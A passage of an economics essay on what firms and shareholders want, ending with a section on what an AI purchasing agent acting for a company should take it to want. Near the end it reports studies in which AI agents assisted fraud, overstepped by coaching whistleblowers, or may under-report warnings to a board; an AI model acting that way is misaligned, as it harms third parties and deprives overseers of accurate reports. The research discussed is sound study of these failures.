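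Suppose a workshop earns 10 in a good year and loses 10 in a bad one, and 60 percent of years are good. It closes if it cannot cover a loss. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the owner does best by keeping a cash reserve of 20, which earns no interest, and taking out everything above that. A larger reserve would make the workshop less likely to close, but not by enough to justify delaying the owner's withdrawals.

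Three bad years in a row will close the workshop even if its reserve is full, and the chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent. The risk is higher when the reserve is lower, so the chance of closing within the next three years is always at least 6.4 percent. The workshop is therefore certain to close eventually, and on average it lasts about 21 years.

A more cautious owner might take out only 1 a year. The workshop earns 2 a year on average, so her reserve tends to grow, and it may become so large that no run of bad years ever exhausts it. She gives up profit for this chance that the workshop will last forever. Even if she is paid forever, her payments are worth only 20 in today's money, while the first owner's are worth about 38.

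Dutta and Radner proved this for a more general case, in which the owner also chooses how much risk to take. They then asked whether investors would refuse to fund anyone who did not maximize profit. Suppose investors can get 8 percent elsewhere, and an unusually good business could pay them 12. Its owner can promise them 8 and use the rest to build a larger reserve. Investors could prevent this only if anyone could immediately copy the best businesses. If they can't, and each generation of new firms includes some cautious ones that find funding and could last forever, profit maximizers eventually make up a negligible share of all firms.

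This result concerns the very long run, and it depends on the model. Dutta and Radner left out takeovers, for example, although a bidder might buy the cautious workshop to pay out its reserve. They thought the threat of takeovers might limit such reserves without eliminating them. In other economists' models, firms reinvest what they earn, and profit maximizers grow fastest and come to dominate. The argument from survival is therefore a reason to look for profit maximization in certain conditions, but it can't replace evidence about what firms do.

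### What would reveal an objective

Varian (1984), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis*, showed how to test for profit maximization without knowing what goes on inside a firm, using only prices and the amounts the firm buys and sells. If a firm maximizes profit and its technology stays the same, its choice in each year should earn at least as much at that year's prices as its choice in any other year would have.

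Suppose a firm's output sells for 10 a unit and its input costs 5 a unit. The firm turns 4 units of input into 3 units of output in the first year, and 7 into 6 in the second.

| | Revenue at first-year prices | Cost at first-year prices | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year's choice | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Second year's choice | 60 | 35 | 25 |

The firm fails the test because it earned 10 in the first year when it could have earned 25 by using the second year's method, if that method was already available.

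The firm might instead have turned 7 inputs into 4 outputs in the second year, after the price of its output rose to 20. That choice would have earned only 5 at the first year's prices, but at the second year's prices it would have earned 45, compared with 40 for the first year's choice. The firm would then pass the test, because each choice earned more than the other at the prices of the year it was made. But the test compares only the firm's own choices, so a firm that never discovered its best plan could pass every year.

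Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, argued that how far a firm falls short of maximum profit matters more than whether it falls short at all. Hardly any firm maximizes profit exactly, and with enough data a statistical test will always show this. Varian measured the shortfall as the extra profit the firm could have made, as a percentage of the profit it did make. In the example, the firm made 10 and could have made 15 more, a shortfall of 150 percent. He suggested 5 percent as a reasonable limit for calling a firm approximately a profit maximizer.

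One failure does not show what else the firm wants. The manager in the example may have wanted a quiet life, or the owners may have been afraid of expanding. Perhaps nobody knew how to make 6 outputs from 7 inputs until the second year. Varian noted that if a firm's better choices mostly come later, it has probably been learning or has acquired new technology. The firm may also have made a mistake. Miguel Almunia and three co-authors (2024) compared the tax records of buyers and sellers in Uganda and found that some firms misreported their transactions in ways that raised their own tax bills, which serves no obvious aim.

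The choice between the dirty and clean processes raises the same difficulty. A company that uses the clean process earns 100 when it could earn 150, so it fails the test by 50 percent. It may care about the people downstream, or its engineers may not know that the dirty process exists. An economist could separate these explanations by comparing similar companies whose pollution would do different amounts of damage. Companies that care about the people downstream should be more likely to choose the clean process where the damage would be greater, while the amount of damage should not affect the choice of companies that don't know about the dirty process.

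Varian also described a weaker test, which a firm passes if it produces its output as cheaply as it can. Passing is poor evidence of a profit motive, because a charity that runs a hospital also has good reason not to waste money.

### The same price in rich and poor neighbourhoods

Supermarket chains are a good place to test for profit maximization because they are large, experienced and have detailed sales data. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow (2019) studied 73 American chains of food stores, drugstores and general discount stores. Shoppers are much more sensitive to price in some neighbourhoods than in others, so a chain could earn more by charging different prices in different stores. But most chains charged nearly the same price everywhere. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain gave up about $16 million a year by doing this.

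The study found that differences in average prices between chains were broadly what profit maximization would predict, but price differences between stores in the same chain were not.

The estimate of $16 million assumes that the chains could have set better local prices without other costs. Managers cited inertia within their companies and concern for the brand, since a shopper who finds the same cereal cheaper across town may feel cheated. Chains also have difficulty estimating how one store's customers will respond to a price change. If these costs are large enough, uniform prices may be more profitable.

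Newer evidence suggests that technology is part of the explanation. Diego Aparicio, Zachary Metzman and Roberto Rigobon (2024) found that online grocers' prices varied more by location than those of physical stores, and that pricing algorithms could set different prices for different delivery postcodes. Online grocers presumably don't want profit any more than other grocers do, but they can change prices more cheaply.

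Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, found that uniform pricing is more common for some products than for others, even within a single category of food. They also found that poorer cities have fewer chains and less variety on the shelves. A chain that charges the same price everywhere can still decide where to open stores and what to stock in them, so a test based only on its prices might miss the decisions in which it responds most to local demand.

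### Giving up value to meet a target

Managers sometimes admit that they give up value. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed finance chiefs and other senior financial executives at 401 American firms, and interviewed some executives at length. They asked what the company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it seemed likely to miss its earnings target.

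| Possible response | Executives who agreed |
|---|---|
| Cut spending on research, advertising, maintenance and the like | 80% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value | 55% |
| Change accounting assumptions, such as those for pensions | 8% |

In answer to another question, 78 percent said they would give up some economic value to make earnings smoother from year to year.

Such a company may well fail Varian's test, but its executives are not necessarily indifferent to shareholders. Most executives in the survey thought they were making the right choice, because investors punish companies severely for missing a target. One compared a missed target to a cockroach, because anyone who sees one assumes there are hundreds more. Suppose delaying a project lowers a company's long-run value by 2, while missing a target would lower its share price by 10 for a year. A manager who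 wants the highest share price this year should delay the project, but one who serves shareholders with no plans to sell should not. The survey is therefore better evidence against the claim that firms maximize long-run profit than against the claim that managers care about the current share price.

More than three-quarters of the executives also agreed that managers want to meet targets partly to protect their reputations outside the company, and one said that missing the target would mean losing the job. Any shareholders' money that managers give up for this reason is an agency cost. Pressure from the stock market seems to be only part of the reason managers try to meet targets, because 59 percent of the private firms would delay a project, slightly more than among the public ones, though the survey included only 46 private firms.

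Only about 10 percent of the executives whom Graham and colleagues approached took part, and those who did may not be typical. They were also describing what they might do rather than what they had done. Friedman would have dismissed the survey, but his comparison with the very old is not quite fair here. People in their eighties may have no idea why they are still alive, whereas a finance chief knows whether she would cut the research budget to meet a target and has little reason to invent an unflattering answer.

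### Owners who love wine

The assumption that firms maximize profit predicts their behavior less well when owners enjoy the business for its own sake. Fiona Scott Morton and Joel Podolny (2002) asked the owners of California wineries why they were in the business and compared their answers with the wine they made. Some owners mainly wanted to make money, while others cared more about making excellent wine or living on a vineyard. Those with strong non-financial motives were more likely to make high-quality wine.

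These owners also affect their competitors. If one owner is happy to run a fine vineyard for a return of 3 percent, an owner who needs 8 percent will find it hard to compete with her and may do better with cheaper wine. The argument from survival then works in reverse, since the owner who insists on the higher return leaves that part of the market. The owner who accepts 3 percent doesn't need outside investors' approval, as long as she can cover her costs or pay for her losses herself.

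This is among the better evidence of what owners want, because the researchers asked about motives separately instead of inferring them from low profits. But the industry is unusually romantic, and fewer people would probably accept a low return because they enjoy making a product like cement.

### Pollution by private and public companies

Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2020) compared the greenhouse gas emissions of American companies from 2007 to 2016, adjusting for industry, location and other characteristics. Independent private companies were less likely than public ones to pollute or to be penalized by the Environmental Protection Agency. Private companies owned by investment firms, such as private equity funds, were no different from public ones.

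That second result suggests that the stock market itself is not the cause. Investment firms and public companies may both pursue profit more single-mindedly than a family would. But families who dislike pollution may also be more inclined to keep their companies private, in which case private ownership reflects their values and does not cause cleaner production. Public companies with more of their shares in mutual funds emitted less, so professional investors do not always push companies towards pollution.

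Emissions data don't show what a company's managers knew. Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales (2017) had better evidence about DuPont's PFOA pollution, because lawsuits had made internal documents public. They concluded from the documents that the managers knew enough about the danger to rule out ignorance as an explanation, and they also ruled out bad governance. Although the pollution eventually cost DuPont about $1 billion, it was the profitable choice if managers thought the company had a reasonable chance of not getting caught.

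A simplified calculation shows how this could be so. In 1984, DuPont could have burned the waste for $19 million. Suppose its managers expected to pay $1 billion thirty years later if the company was caught. At an interest rate of 10 percent, that payment was worth about $57 million in 1984. Burning the waste would then have been more profitable only if they thought the chance of paying was more than one in three.

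This is strong evidence that a profit objective fits one very harmful decision, but little evidence about how often companies decide this way. Researchers can read DuPont's documents only because people sued it, and they would have no such record from a chemical company that burned its waste in the same year.

### Where a profit objective predicts well

The assumption that firms maximize profit works best for predicting how whole industries respond to a change in wages, prices or taxes, since Alchian's reasoning applies there even if managers act out of habit. It also predicts well for large companies with professional investors when the stakes are high and managers can estimate them, as at DuPont. The companies that signed the Business Roundtable's promise to stakeholders fit this pattern too, since few changed their stated purpose afterwards.

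The assumption that firms maximize profit does worse at predicting details, such as the price of cereal in one store, when finding the best choice is difficult or expensive, because the grocer may not know the best price. It also does badly when a target is about to fall due, because the finance chief is worried about this quarter's share price or her career. It does badly too when owners, such as those of a winery, enjoy what they make and can afford to earn less, because they have an aim other than profit.

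A study could distinguish between aims by changing a company's profit separately from its effects on other people. For example, a government could find several hundred companies choosing between the dirty and clean processes and offer each a randomly chosen payment for using the clean one. A company that gives no weight to outsiders' damage would choose the clean process only if paid more than 50, while one that gives it a weight of 0.5 would need more than 20.

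| Weight on damage | Payment of 10 | Payment of 30 | Payment of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dirty | Dirty | Clean |
| 0.5 | Dirty | Clean | Clean |
| 1 | Clean | Clean | Clean |

The researchers would need to record the managers' forecasts beforehand, so that they did not mistake a bad estimate for a different aim. They would also need to compare places where the pollution would do different amounts of damage but the risk of a lawsuit was the same. Otherwise they could not tell whether a company was trying to avoid lawsuits or to protect its neighbours.

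Even this would show only that the company acts as if it had an objective. To find out whether the objective was the company's own, the researchers could wait until the whole board had changed, then ask the new directors privately which process they would choose. If nearly all of them would give damage no weight, but the company still chose as if damage had a weight of 0.5, the most likely explanation would be the company's procedures.

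## What shareholders want and whether their wants can be combined

A company can follow the instruction "do what the shareholders want" only if somebody can find out what each shareholder wants and combine those wants. The company's behaviour is a poor guide to what they want, because managers make most of its decisions and fund managers cast many of its shareholders' votes. If shareholders care about more than money and disagree about the rest, there may be no single ranking of the company's options that counts as theirs.

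### Pension savers who voted on their own money

People may say they care about the environment when saying so has no consequences for them. Bauer, Ruof and Smeets (2021), in *Get Real!*, avoided this problem by working with a Dutch pension fund for shop workers that let its members make a real decision. The members had reason to worry about returns, because the fund had not raised pensions in line with inflation in eight of the previous ten years.

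The fund was already pressing companies to act on three of the United Nations' development goals, including climate action. In June 2018 the researchers invited 24,776 members to vote on whether the fund should add a fourth, responsible consumption and production. The board promised to follow the majority. Of the 1,669 members who voted, 67.9 percent wanted the fourth goal, 10.8 percent opposed it and the rest had no opinion. The fund then held talks with 568 companies in 2019, up from 394 the year before.

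Some members may have voted for the fourth goal because they expected it to raise returns. But of the 208 who expected it to lower returns, 57.7 percent still voted for it and 30.3 percent voted against. This is the study's most important finding, though the group is small. Nobody told members how much they might lose, so someone willing to give up one euro a year and someone willing to give up a hundred would both have voted yes.

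Only 6.7 percent of the invited members took part, and people who care about such goals may be more likely to answer. Supporters of the Dutch green party, for example, were somewhat overrepresented, but the fourth goal had majority support among the voters of every party except one. Participants were also older and better paid than the average member, but Bauer and colleagues found that such people were less keen on the fourth goal. The vote is good evidence that many savers want something besides money, but it doesn't show how much money they would give up for it.

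### Paying for a good cause but not for its size

In *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022) measured how much investors would pay to satisfy such wants. They offered 196 experienced Dutch investors a choice between two funds with the same risk and past returns. One fund also cut carbon dioxide emissions, by half a ton for some investors and by five tons for others. They raised that fund's fee until each investor switched to the other fund. They then invested €1,000 for each of ten randomly chosen participants according to their answers, and paid for real emission cuts.

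With equal fees, 93 percent preferred the greener fund. On average, investors would pay €42.49 extra to save half a ton and €48.78 to save five tons, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They had understood the figures, since 95 percent could recall the exact amount afterwards. When Heeb and colleagues varied the funds' past returns instead, other investors did respond to size. They would pay €12.82 for an advantage of half a percentage point and €121.22 for one of five points.

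This fits poorly with the theory of shareholder welfare, in which each shareholder gives the damage a fixed weight, λ. The investors guessed that saving a ton of carbon dioxide costs about €99. If a ton is worth that much, those offered a saving of half a ton gave the damage a weight of about 0.86, and those offered five tons about 0.10. A sole owner would choose the clean process with the first weight and the dirty one with the second.

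People who pay for the satisfaction of choosing the greener option may also vote for changes that cost more than they are worth, since a small shareholder bears so little of the cost. Investors do better when they can compare options. When shown two green funds side by side, they would pay 28 percent more for the one that saved ten times as much. In an experiment by Jean-François Bonnefon and co-authors, people paid in proportion to the amount a company donated. Voters might therefore choose more sensibly if the ballot stated the damage in money.

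Shareholders would also need accurate information. Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025), in *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, found that the median small investor expected a green investment of €10,000 to offset 10 percent of an average person's carbon footprint. The median academic expert expected 2 percent, and the experts' most common answer was zero.

### How much people say they would give up

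For *Private sanctions* (2024), Hart, Thesmar and Zingales surveyed 2,915 Americans a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Each person imagined being a shareholder, employee or customer of a company that refused to leave Russia. The researchers randomly varied what it would cost to sell the shares, quit the job or shop elsewhere. Sixty-six percent said they would break with the company if it cost them nothing, slightly more than half if it cost $100, and 43 percent if it cost $500.

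Unlike the Dutch investors, the imaginary shareholders responded to the size of their effect. They were about 13 percentage points more likely to sell if selling would lower the share price by 5 percent than if it would have no effect. If selling would lower the price by 2 percent, they were about 7 points more likely to sell, though that difference could be due to chance.

The sacrifices were hypothetical, and people may be more generous with money they don't have to hand over. When Hart and colleagues let participants give 50 cents of their $3 fee to Ukrainian relief, 18 percent did. The cause also matters, since only 32 percent of the same participants would have turned down Elon Musk's high price for Twitter to keep the company independent.

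Scott Hirst and co-authors asked investors more directly about returns, in research that Hart and colleagues summarize. On average, investors would give up between 1.76 and 2.53 percent out of a possible return of 10 percent to advance a social goal. But about a third would give up nothing for any of the four goals offered, so Friedman's guess about shareholders was right for a large group of them.

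### The votes of 2021 and after

Hart and Zingales see votes at several companies in 2021 as a sign that shareholders now want more than money. At DuPont, 81 percent approved a proposal for the company to report how much plastic it releases each year and to assess how well its pollution policies work. At ExxonMobil, 64 percent approved a proposal for the company to explain whether its lobbying fits the goal of keeping global warming well below 2 degrees.

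The 2021 majorities are weak evidence that anyone was willing to give up profit. Both proposals were requests for information, and neither would have required DuPont to make less plastic or ExxonMobil to sell less oil. A report costs a large company little, and an investor who cares only about money may want to read it, because pollution can lead to lawsuits and new taxes. Funds voting on behalf of other people also cast most of the votes, and almost all of them believe they must vote for whatever makes the shares more valuable. If they followed that rule, they supported the proposals because they thought disclosure was good for the share price.

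Support has since fallen. Fourteen environmental proposals won majorities at large American companies in 2022, two in 2024 and none in 2025, according to Mondaq's *No environmental shareholder resolutions passed during 2025 proxy season* (2025). Mishra (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, reports that average support for environmental and social proposals fell from 15.5 percent in the first half of 2024 to 9.7 percent in the first half of 2026, when none won a majority.

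Average support fell partly because a larger share of proposals now comes from conservative activists who object to companies' climate or diversity policies. Their proposals averaged only about 1.6 percent support in 2026. Without them, average support rose slightly, from 14.3 percent in 2025 to 15.2 percent in 2026. Morningstar's *6 Charts on Sustainability and Governance Proxy-Voting Trends in 2026* (2026) also shows a small rise, from 16.8 to 18.0 percent, but shareholders voted on fewer than 100 such proposals, compared with over 300 two years earlier.

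Mishra suggests that investors have become less supportive partly because more proposals tell companies what to do and partly because companies already disclose more. Some investors may also fear a political backlash. The first explanation would fit investors who like reports but not sacrifices. The others could be true even if the people whose savings are invested care as much as they did in 2021.

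### Investors who choose how their shares vote

BlackRock reports that in the second quarter of 2026, clients with $3.96 trillion in its index funds could choose how their shares were voted, and clients with $923 billion, or 23 percent of the eligible money, did. Its *Investment Stewardship Voting Spotlight* (2026) reports that clients with more than three-quarters of BlackRock's public share investments leave the voting to its standard policies. Clients with another $208 billion have chosen its climate programme.

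Vanguard's programme is aimed more at individuals. ThinkAdvisor's *Vanguard Adds $1.4T S&P Funds to Investor Proxy Program* (2025) reports that more than 80,000 of them chose a policy in 2025. Vanguard planned to open the programme to investors in its 500 Index Fund in 2026. Vanguard (2025) put participation at nearly 10 percent of clients who held the eligible funds directly in Vanguard accounts. This is much higher than the 2 percent of small investors who joined an earlier pilot, but people with direct accounts are more likely to take part than those who invest through other firms.

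The investors who did choose a policy disagreed, and no policy attracted more than 35 percent of them. ESG Today's *Vanguard Finds ESG Voting Policy by Far the Most Popular Choice* reports that 28 percent of women and 16 percent of men picked the policy that favours environmental and social proposals, while 14 percent of women and 26 percent of men picked one that avoids supporting them. These choices are better evidence of investors' own views than a fund manager's votes are, though investors don't obviously give anything up by choosing a policy.

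### Three shareholders who go round in a circle

When no policy has majority support, the company needs a way to combine its shareholders' views. Suppose the company choosing between the dirty and clean processes could also fit a filter to the dirty one, which would reduce profit from 150 to 135 and damage from 60 to 40. Its three shareholders have equal stakes, and each scores an option by its profit minus a weight times its damage. Carla thinks the filter would reduce damage only to 55.

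| | Weight on damage | Dirty | Filter | Clean | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 | 120 | 115 | 100 | Dirty, filter, clean |
| Ben | 0.85 | 99 | 101 | 100 | Filter, clean, dirty |
| Carla | 1 | 90 | 80 | 100 | Clean, dirty, filter |

Anna and Carla prefer the dirty process to the filter, Anna and Ben prefer the filter to the clean process, and Ben and Carla prefer the clean process to the dirty one. Whichever option the company chooses, two of its three shareholders would prefer a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. As in the discursive dilemma, the majority is inconsistent even though each individual is consistent.

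The result then depends on the order of the votes. If the board starts with dirty against filter and puts the winner against clean, the clean process wins. If it starts with filter against clean, the dirty process wins, and if it starts with clean against dirty, the filter wins.

According to Chicago Booth Review, Hart and Zingales have argued that asking shareholders has no downside, because those who care only about profit will reject anything that reduces it. That is true of such shareholders, who would all rank the dirty process first, but asking Anna, Ben and Carla lets whoever writes the ballot decide the outcome.

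### Arrow's theorem and its limits

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. One might want a rule for turning shareholders' rankings into a single ranking for the company to meet these conditions:

- It works for any rankings that the shareholders might have.
- It always produces a complete and consistent ranking.
- If every shareholder prefers one option to another, the company's ranking puts that option higher.
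- The order of any two options depends only on how the shareholders rank those two.
- No single shareholder's preferences always decide the result.

When there are three or more options, no rule meets all five.

Hart and Zingales reply that countries hold elections despite Arrow's theorem, and that companies could use improved methods such as ranked-choice voting. But these methods don't remove a cycle. Each process is one shareholder's first choice, so a ranked-choice vote would begin with a three-way tie. An objective must also rank whatever options come up next, while an election only has to produce a winner.

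Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings. A company could instead add up the scores, which gives the dirty process 309, the clean one 300 and the filter 296. But Carla would then have a reason to understate her score for the dirty process. If she reported 75 instead of 90, its total would fall to 294 and the clean process would win.

Hart and colleagues do a similar calculation for McDonald's, which recorded a $1.4 billion charge for leaving Russia. They multiply a willingness to pay of about $250 by its 70 million daily customers and 2 million workers, which gives a total of more than $18 billion in favour of leaving. Unlike a vote, this method measures how much people care. But the $250 comes from Americans answering a hypothetical question, and many of the customers live in countries where people see the war differently.

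A single yes-or-no question avoids the problem, because a cycle needs at least three options. Partly for this reason, Bauer and colleagues offered their pension savers only two policies. With three, a saver who expected her favourite to lose might have voted for her second choice to keep out the third. Most shareholder proposals are also yes-or-no votes, but a series of them can bring the cycle back. If the company with the filter held one vote a year, its shareholders could replace the dirty process with the clean one, then the clean one with the filter, and then the filter with the dirty process.

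The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles also disappear when the options can be put in an order where each voter likes them less the further they are, in either direction, from that voter's favourite. Here the order runs from the dirtiest process to the cleanest, with the filter in the middle. Anna prefers dirtier processes to cleaner ones, and Ben likes the filter best. Carla causes the cycle because she ranks the filter below both of the others. If she accepted that it would reduce the damage to 40, she would score it at 95 and rank it second. The filter would then beat each of the other options by two votes to one.

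By the same reasoning, shareholders' wants can be combined into an objective if they agree about each option's profit and damage and differ only in the weight they put on damage. Between any two options, shareholders above a certain weight prefer the cleaner one and those below it prefer the dirtier one. The shareholder with the middle weight is therefore always on the winning side, so the majority ranks the options as that shareholder does. Here that shareholder is Ben, so the company's assigned objective would be profit minus 0.85 times the damage.

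This is encouraging for Hart and Zingales, whose models assume such agreement. But real shareholders often disagree about the facts, and they care about more than one issue. One shareholder may be strict about pollution and relaxed about political donations, and another the opposite. If plans combine both issues, nobody can arrange them all along a single line.

### Votes by share, large holders and people who sell

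Shareholders have votes in proportion to the shares they own. If Anna owned 40 percent of the company, Ben 35 percent and Carla 25 percent, the cycle would remain, because any two of them could outvote the third. If Anna bought another 11 percent, she would have a majority, so the cycle would end and the company would maximize profit minus half the damage. A controlling shareholder can thus give a company a clear objective, but only because the other shareholders' wants don't affect the outcome.

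Founders whose shares carry extra votes, as at Meta, can have this power without owning most of the company. Mishra reports that proposals to abolish such shares received 28.4 percent support on average in 2026. If insiders cast 55 percent of the votes, all against, then 63 percent of the other votes were in favour.

A large fund can distort the result without controlling the company. Suppose a fund holds 20 percent of the shares, and its investors favour a proposal 60 to 40. The other shareholders cast 37 percent of all votes for it and 43 percent against. If the fund splits its votes as its investors would, the proposal fails 49 to 51. If the fund casts all its votes in favour, the proposal passes 57 to 43. Programmes like BlackRock's and Vanguard's reduce this distortion, though only for investors who make a choice.

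Shareholders can also leave. Suppose the company with the filter adopts the clean process, and Anna, who likes it least, sells to someone who thinks like Carla. The clean process now has a secure majority. If the company had started with the dirty process, Ben would have liked it least and might have sold to someone who thinks like Anna, which would have made the dirty process secure. The company could therefore end up clean or dirty with the same three initial shareholders, depending on which policy came first. In either case, most shareholders surveyed later would be content. Investors in index funds can't leave a company whose policy they dislike, because they can't sell one company and keep the rest.

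### Evidence that would settle the two questions

The best test of whether shareholders want more than money would be a binding vote in which they are told what their choice would cost them. Smeets, Bauer and colleagues (2025) have registered a trial that comes close, in which Dutch pension savers decide whether their fund should make five times as many investments with a social purpose, possibly at lower returns. A better trial would tell some savers that the change would cost them €10 a year and others €50 or €200, and would also vary how much good the change would do. If support fell as the cost rose but did not vary with the amount of good, savers would be paying to feel good. If support varied with both, a manager could estimate how much weight savers put on other people's interests.

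To test whether shareholders' wants can be combined, researchers could ask several thousand shareholders in one company to rank at least three plans that it might really adopt. Half of them could first receive independent estimates of each plan's profit and damage. The researchers would record how many shares each person held and what each person expected the plans to do, then check each half for cycles, in which plan A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If cycles were common only in the half without estimates, better information would be enough to give the company an objective that most of its shareholders' votes supported. If they were equally common in both halves, someone would still have to decide which plans went on the ballot and in what order.

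## What an AI agent acting for a company should take the company to want

A company can now hand much of its purchasing to an AI agent, a program that compares suppliers, negotiates and places orders with little supervision. Directors can leave the company's aim undecided for years and settle hard cases as they come up, but an agent that places hundreds of orders a day needs a rule for cases nobody foresaw, and that rule will imply a view about what the company wants.

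### Whose instructions count

The agent's principal, the party whose instructions it must follow, is the company and not the employee who types them. But a company can give instructions only through people. Suppose the board lets the chief executive run the business, and the chief executive lets a purchasing manager spend up to 10,000 on an order. If the manager tells the agent to spend 50,000, she is not speaking for the company, and the agent should wait until someone authorized to spend that much confirms the order. An investor with 30 percent of the shares can help replace the board, but has no more right than a customer to tell the agent what to buy.

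Judges developed the law of agency for human agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) examines how well it fits software. An agent's authority covers what the principal has told it to do and what it reasonably understands the task to require. Suppose an assistant is told to send a document overnight, for at most $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. She may choose a courier at $95 over the post office at $75 if she has reason to doubt that the post will arrive in time. If she spends $150, she has exceeded her authority and may have to pay the extra $50 herself.

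Human agents also owe their principals loyalty. An agent given $10,000 to buy parts who finds them for $9,000 is not allowed to keep the difference. Riedl and Desai think computer scientists have neglected this duty. They imagine an AI shopping agent that finds the same item at $425 and $450 and buys the more expensive one because the firm that supplies the agent has a deal with that seller. The customer may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. They also think computer scientists have neglected disclosure. A seller needs to know whom an agent represents to judge whether to do business with that principal.

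The comparison with human agents is weakest when something goes wrong. Unlike a human agent, a program cannot agree to serve, and it cannot lose money or go to prison for misconduct. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so the company usually bears the losses from a program's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A seller who reasonably relies on a purchasing agent's order may likewise be able to hold the company to it, even if the order broke an internal spending limit.

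Agency law thus describes well how an AI agent should behave, but its penalties can influence only the people who build and use the agent. Those people have to put the law's duties into the software and check that it follows them.

### Rules from the companies that make the models

Most businesses build their agents on another company's model, which comes with that company's rules. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should treat a business that builds on the model much as an employee would treat a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow an odd instruction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one, but should give the business less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm grows. A business may limit what Claude does for customers, but may not turn Claude against their basic interests. Anthropic also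 wants Claude not to deceive or harm third parties on a principal's behalf.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the version in force at the end of 2025, OpenAI ranked instructions in a chain of command: its own fixed rules first, then instructions from the business that builds on the model, then the user's. A model should pursue only goals that follow from these instructions. OpenAI specifically ruled out its own revenue as a goal, which answers part of Riedl and Desai's worry about loyalty. It also asked models to stay within an agreed scope and be careful about side effects, especially ones that are hard to undo.

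These rules add a party, the AI's developer, that the law of agency was not designed for. A human buyer who put a previous employer's rules above her present employer's would have a serious conflict of interest. With AI agents the conflict is at least disclosed, since a business can read the developer's rules before it signs up. The rules settle whose instructions take priority and what no business may order, but not how much profit a particular business would give up to avoid harming a river.

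### An order for solvent

Suppose an agent is ordering next year's solvent. A cheap solvent commits the company to the dirty process, which earns 150 and does 60 of damage downstream. A clean solvent costs 50 more and commits the company to the clean process. Both are lawful and within the budget. The agent's instructions are to buy enough for the year on good terms, and the people who wrote them did not consider the river.

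On the contractual view, a company has no wishes of its own, so the agent needs to find out who has the right to decide whatever its instructions leave open. For a routine order, that may be the purchasing manager. For other decisions, it is whoever appointed her or someone higher, up to the board. The agent should still distinguish her decisions from her personal preferences. If she favours the cheap solvent because its salesman takes her to lunch, following that preference would add to the agency costs that shareholders bear.

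If the company should maximize its market value, the agent should order the cheap solvent unless the pollution is expected to cost the company more than 50. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the company will have to pay for a clean-up costing 200 in today's money. The expected cost is 60, which reduces the profit from the cheap solvent to 90 and makes the clean one the better buy. An agent that can see invoices but not legal advice would miss this cost and order the cheap solvent, even though the clean one would do more for the company's market value.

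To pursue shareholder welfare, the agent would also need to know what the shareholders care about and how the shares are divided. The division matters because, under Hart and Zingales's later rule, a hundred equal shareholders need to care only a little about outsiders to choose the clean solvent, while a sole owner needs to care a great deal. The agent might guess that a widely held company would choose the clean solvent and a family firm the cheap one. But Hart and Zingales want companies to ask their shareholders, and the agent's guess would be a poor substitute for the shareholders' vote.

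A stakeholder theorist who gave everyone's interests equal weight would order the clean solvent, because profit minus damage is 100 with it and 90 with the cheap one. But the cheap solvent's maker also has workers, and counting what they would lose without the order could reverse the result. Unless somebody has fixed the weights and the list of stakeholders, the agent will have to choose them. Jensen's complaint about unaccountable managers then applies to the agent, because nobody elected or appointed it to balance those interests.

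If the company is a group agent, its past commitments matter more than anyone's present opinion, so an AI agent acting for it should follow what the board has adopted rather than poll the members. On the board described earlier, the engineer, the banker and the lawyer would each choose the cheap solvent if the AI agent emailed them separately, but applying the board's scoring policy to the figures it had approved would lead the agent to order the clean one.

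Company law gives no single answer. An ordinary Delaware board may choose either solvent if it honestly believes that the choice serves the company's long-term value. That discretion belongs to the directors and the people to whom they delegate it, so an agent cannot conclude that it may order whichever solvent it likes. Directors' duties also vary by country. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) arranges common-law statutes along a range from shareholder primacy, through enlightened shareholder value and a stakeholder-friendly model, to full stakeholder value. An agent that buys solvent for subsidiaries in several countries may therefore serve boards with different duties. The paper also treats decisions about using AI as part of the board's responsibility for strategy.

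Supporters of all these views could accept that the agent should obey the law, stay within its authority and tell the truth to the people it works for. A board needs accurate figures whatever the company's aim is. If the agent falsely reported that the company would earn only 80 with the clean solvent, a board that gave full weight to the damage would choose the cheap one, with its score of 90, a choice it would reject if it knew the true figure. A false report about the chance of a lawsuit could just as easily mislead a board that cared only about market value.

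These limits can also restrain an agent that has noticed wrongdoing. It should refuse to help with a fraud, but refusing does not authorize it to campaign against the company. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, list both assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers among the failures they found in leading models acting as agents.

The views differ on purchases that are lawful and within budget but harm outsiders. The agent could not work out which solvent to buy just from an instruction to be honest and obey the law.

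### Fewer warnings to the board

Many companies would fill this gap with a sentence about profit. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), the MIT business professor Eric So tested how such a sentence affects an agent's reports. He gave eight AI models the role of financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read one document containing a possible warning sign, rated the sign's severity, and recommended whether to tell the board.

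In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters. In another, near misses were several times as frequent on the night shift as on other shifts. The third concerned a bathroom cleaning product whose eye-irritation score was on the border between two safety categories. Each document also quoted a company expert's reassuring explanation.

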